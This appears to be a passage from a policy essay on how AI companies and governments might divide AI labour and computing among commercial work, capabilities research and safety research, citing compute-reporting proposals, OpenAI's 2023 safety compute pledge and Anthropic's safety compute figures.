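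A company that is short of cash has to sell its AI labour rather than use it for research. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing, while its customers can leave at any time. Patience puts the amount due over the next 12 months at $70 billion, slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If sales fell, Anthropic would still have the chips and could put more of them into research, but it would soon need money to pay for them, so it would have to cut prices and sell as much AI labour as it could. This is not an immediate danger, since by Mowshowitz's count Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, and its share sale in November raised another $81 billion.

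Company law can also affect how a company divides AI labour between research and paid work. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty is general enough to permit many such divisions, so it constrains the directors less than competition does.

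Governments, unlike companies, can benefit from discoveries no matter who makes them. If a new battery raises output across the economy, the government collects more tax even if the inventor earns little. On Erdil and Barnett's own figures, a government seeking industrial strength should therefore give research a larger share of AI labour than a company would. A patient government might start with chip factories and energy, where gains come slowly but last.

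A government at war, or expecting one soon, would want AI labour for intelligence, cyber operations, weapons design and managing existing factories. Ordinary services would come last, even if they earned the most. But the government would first need control of the chips, and private companies own most of them. It could outbid the companies' other customers or require the companies to put its orders first.

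A government could also take over the AI companies. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, proposes turning both companies into public agencies that supply AI as a public good. The proposal would separate AI development from the running of data centres and manage development like a national laboratory. Legislators would then help decide how to divide AI labour between research and public services, and they might well prefer services that voters can see.

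### Limits on AI research done by AI

A government might instead restrict automated AI development, the use of AI labour that Shulman puts first. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the improvement of AI. In a public statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean programming forum.

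A company that moved its AI labour from research to customers would earn more for a while, but could then lose those customers to rivals with better models. This gives companies a strong reason not to act alone. Anthropic first suggested a slowdown in June, on condition that its global peers agreed and that someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

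Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to check whether companies keep to such a limit. Each company would record what every chip does, sort the work into research that makes AI more capable and everything else, and publish the totals, for example every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. In their invented example, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's computing, and the share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent.

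If this happened, the company could do about 2.7 times as much work for customers without any new chips. Prices would fall and AI labour would spread faster through the economy, much as Erdil and Barnett expect. A limit on AI research could therefore speed up the loss of ordinary jobs in the short run. The extra revenue would also pay for more chips, which companies could use for research as soon as the limit ended.

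The proposal depends on telling the two kinds of work apart. A company could hide research on chips it does not report, or describe it as safety work. Dean and Larsen think a determined cheat could defeat their basic method, but that extra checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If this means 6 per cent of all computing, a company with 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, could hide 72,000 of them. That is enough for a sizeable research programme, but far too few to keep up with an unrestricted rival.

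### AI labour reserved for safety research

An owner who assigns AI labour according to its returns has little reason to choose safety research, because if one company finds a way to make advanced AI safer, everyone benefits, including its competitors. Several people have therefore proposed setting aside a fixed share of resources for safety research. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

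OpenAI made the best-known promise by a company. In July 2023 it said it would devote, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team doing this work, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never came close to giving it that share. OpenAI had dissolved the team earlier that month.

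Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the commitment would soon have been small relative to its total computing capacity, because it covered only computing the company had already secured. By OpenAI's own figures, its capacity, measured in electrical power, roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity would have been about 2 per cent of the total by the end of 2025. During an intelligence explosion, a promise to reserve a share of future AI labour would mean little unless the amount reserved grew with the supply.

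Anthropic has published a measurement instead of a quota. It estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research computing in the same week of July 2026, which would be about 4 per cent of all its computing if research took two-thirds of the total. The company cautioned, according to IT之家, that safety research usually needs less computing than training a leading model, so the figure does not measure its total safety effort. One week may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures, which would make later ones easier to trust.

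A reserve of AI labour might achieve more than these shares of computing suggest. Anthropic's agents spent about $18,000 on their project on weak supervisors, so a thousand such projects would cost $18 million, or about 0.2 per cent of what Anthropic spends on computing in a quarter. At that price, a company could run far more safety projects than its staff could check. The project also had a clear score, which many safety problems lack. A company that reserved a tenth of its AI labour for safety would have to find enough well-defined problems for it, and enough people to judge whether the answers were right.
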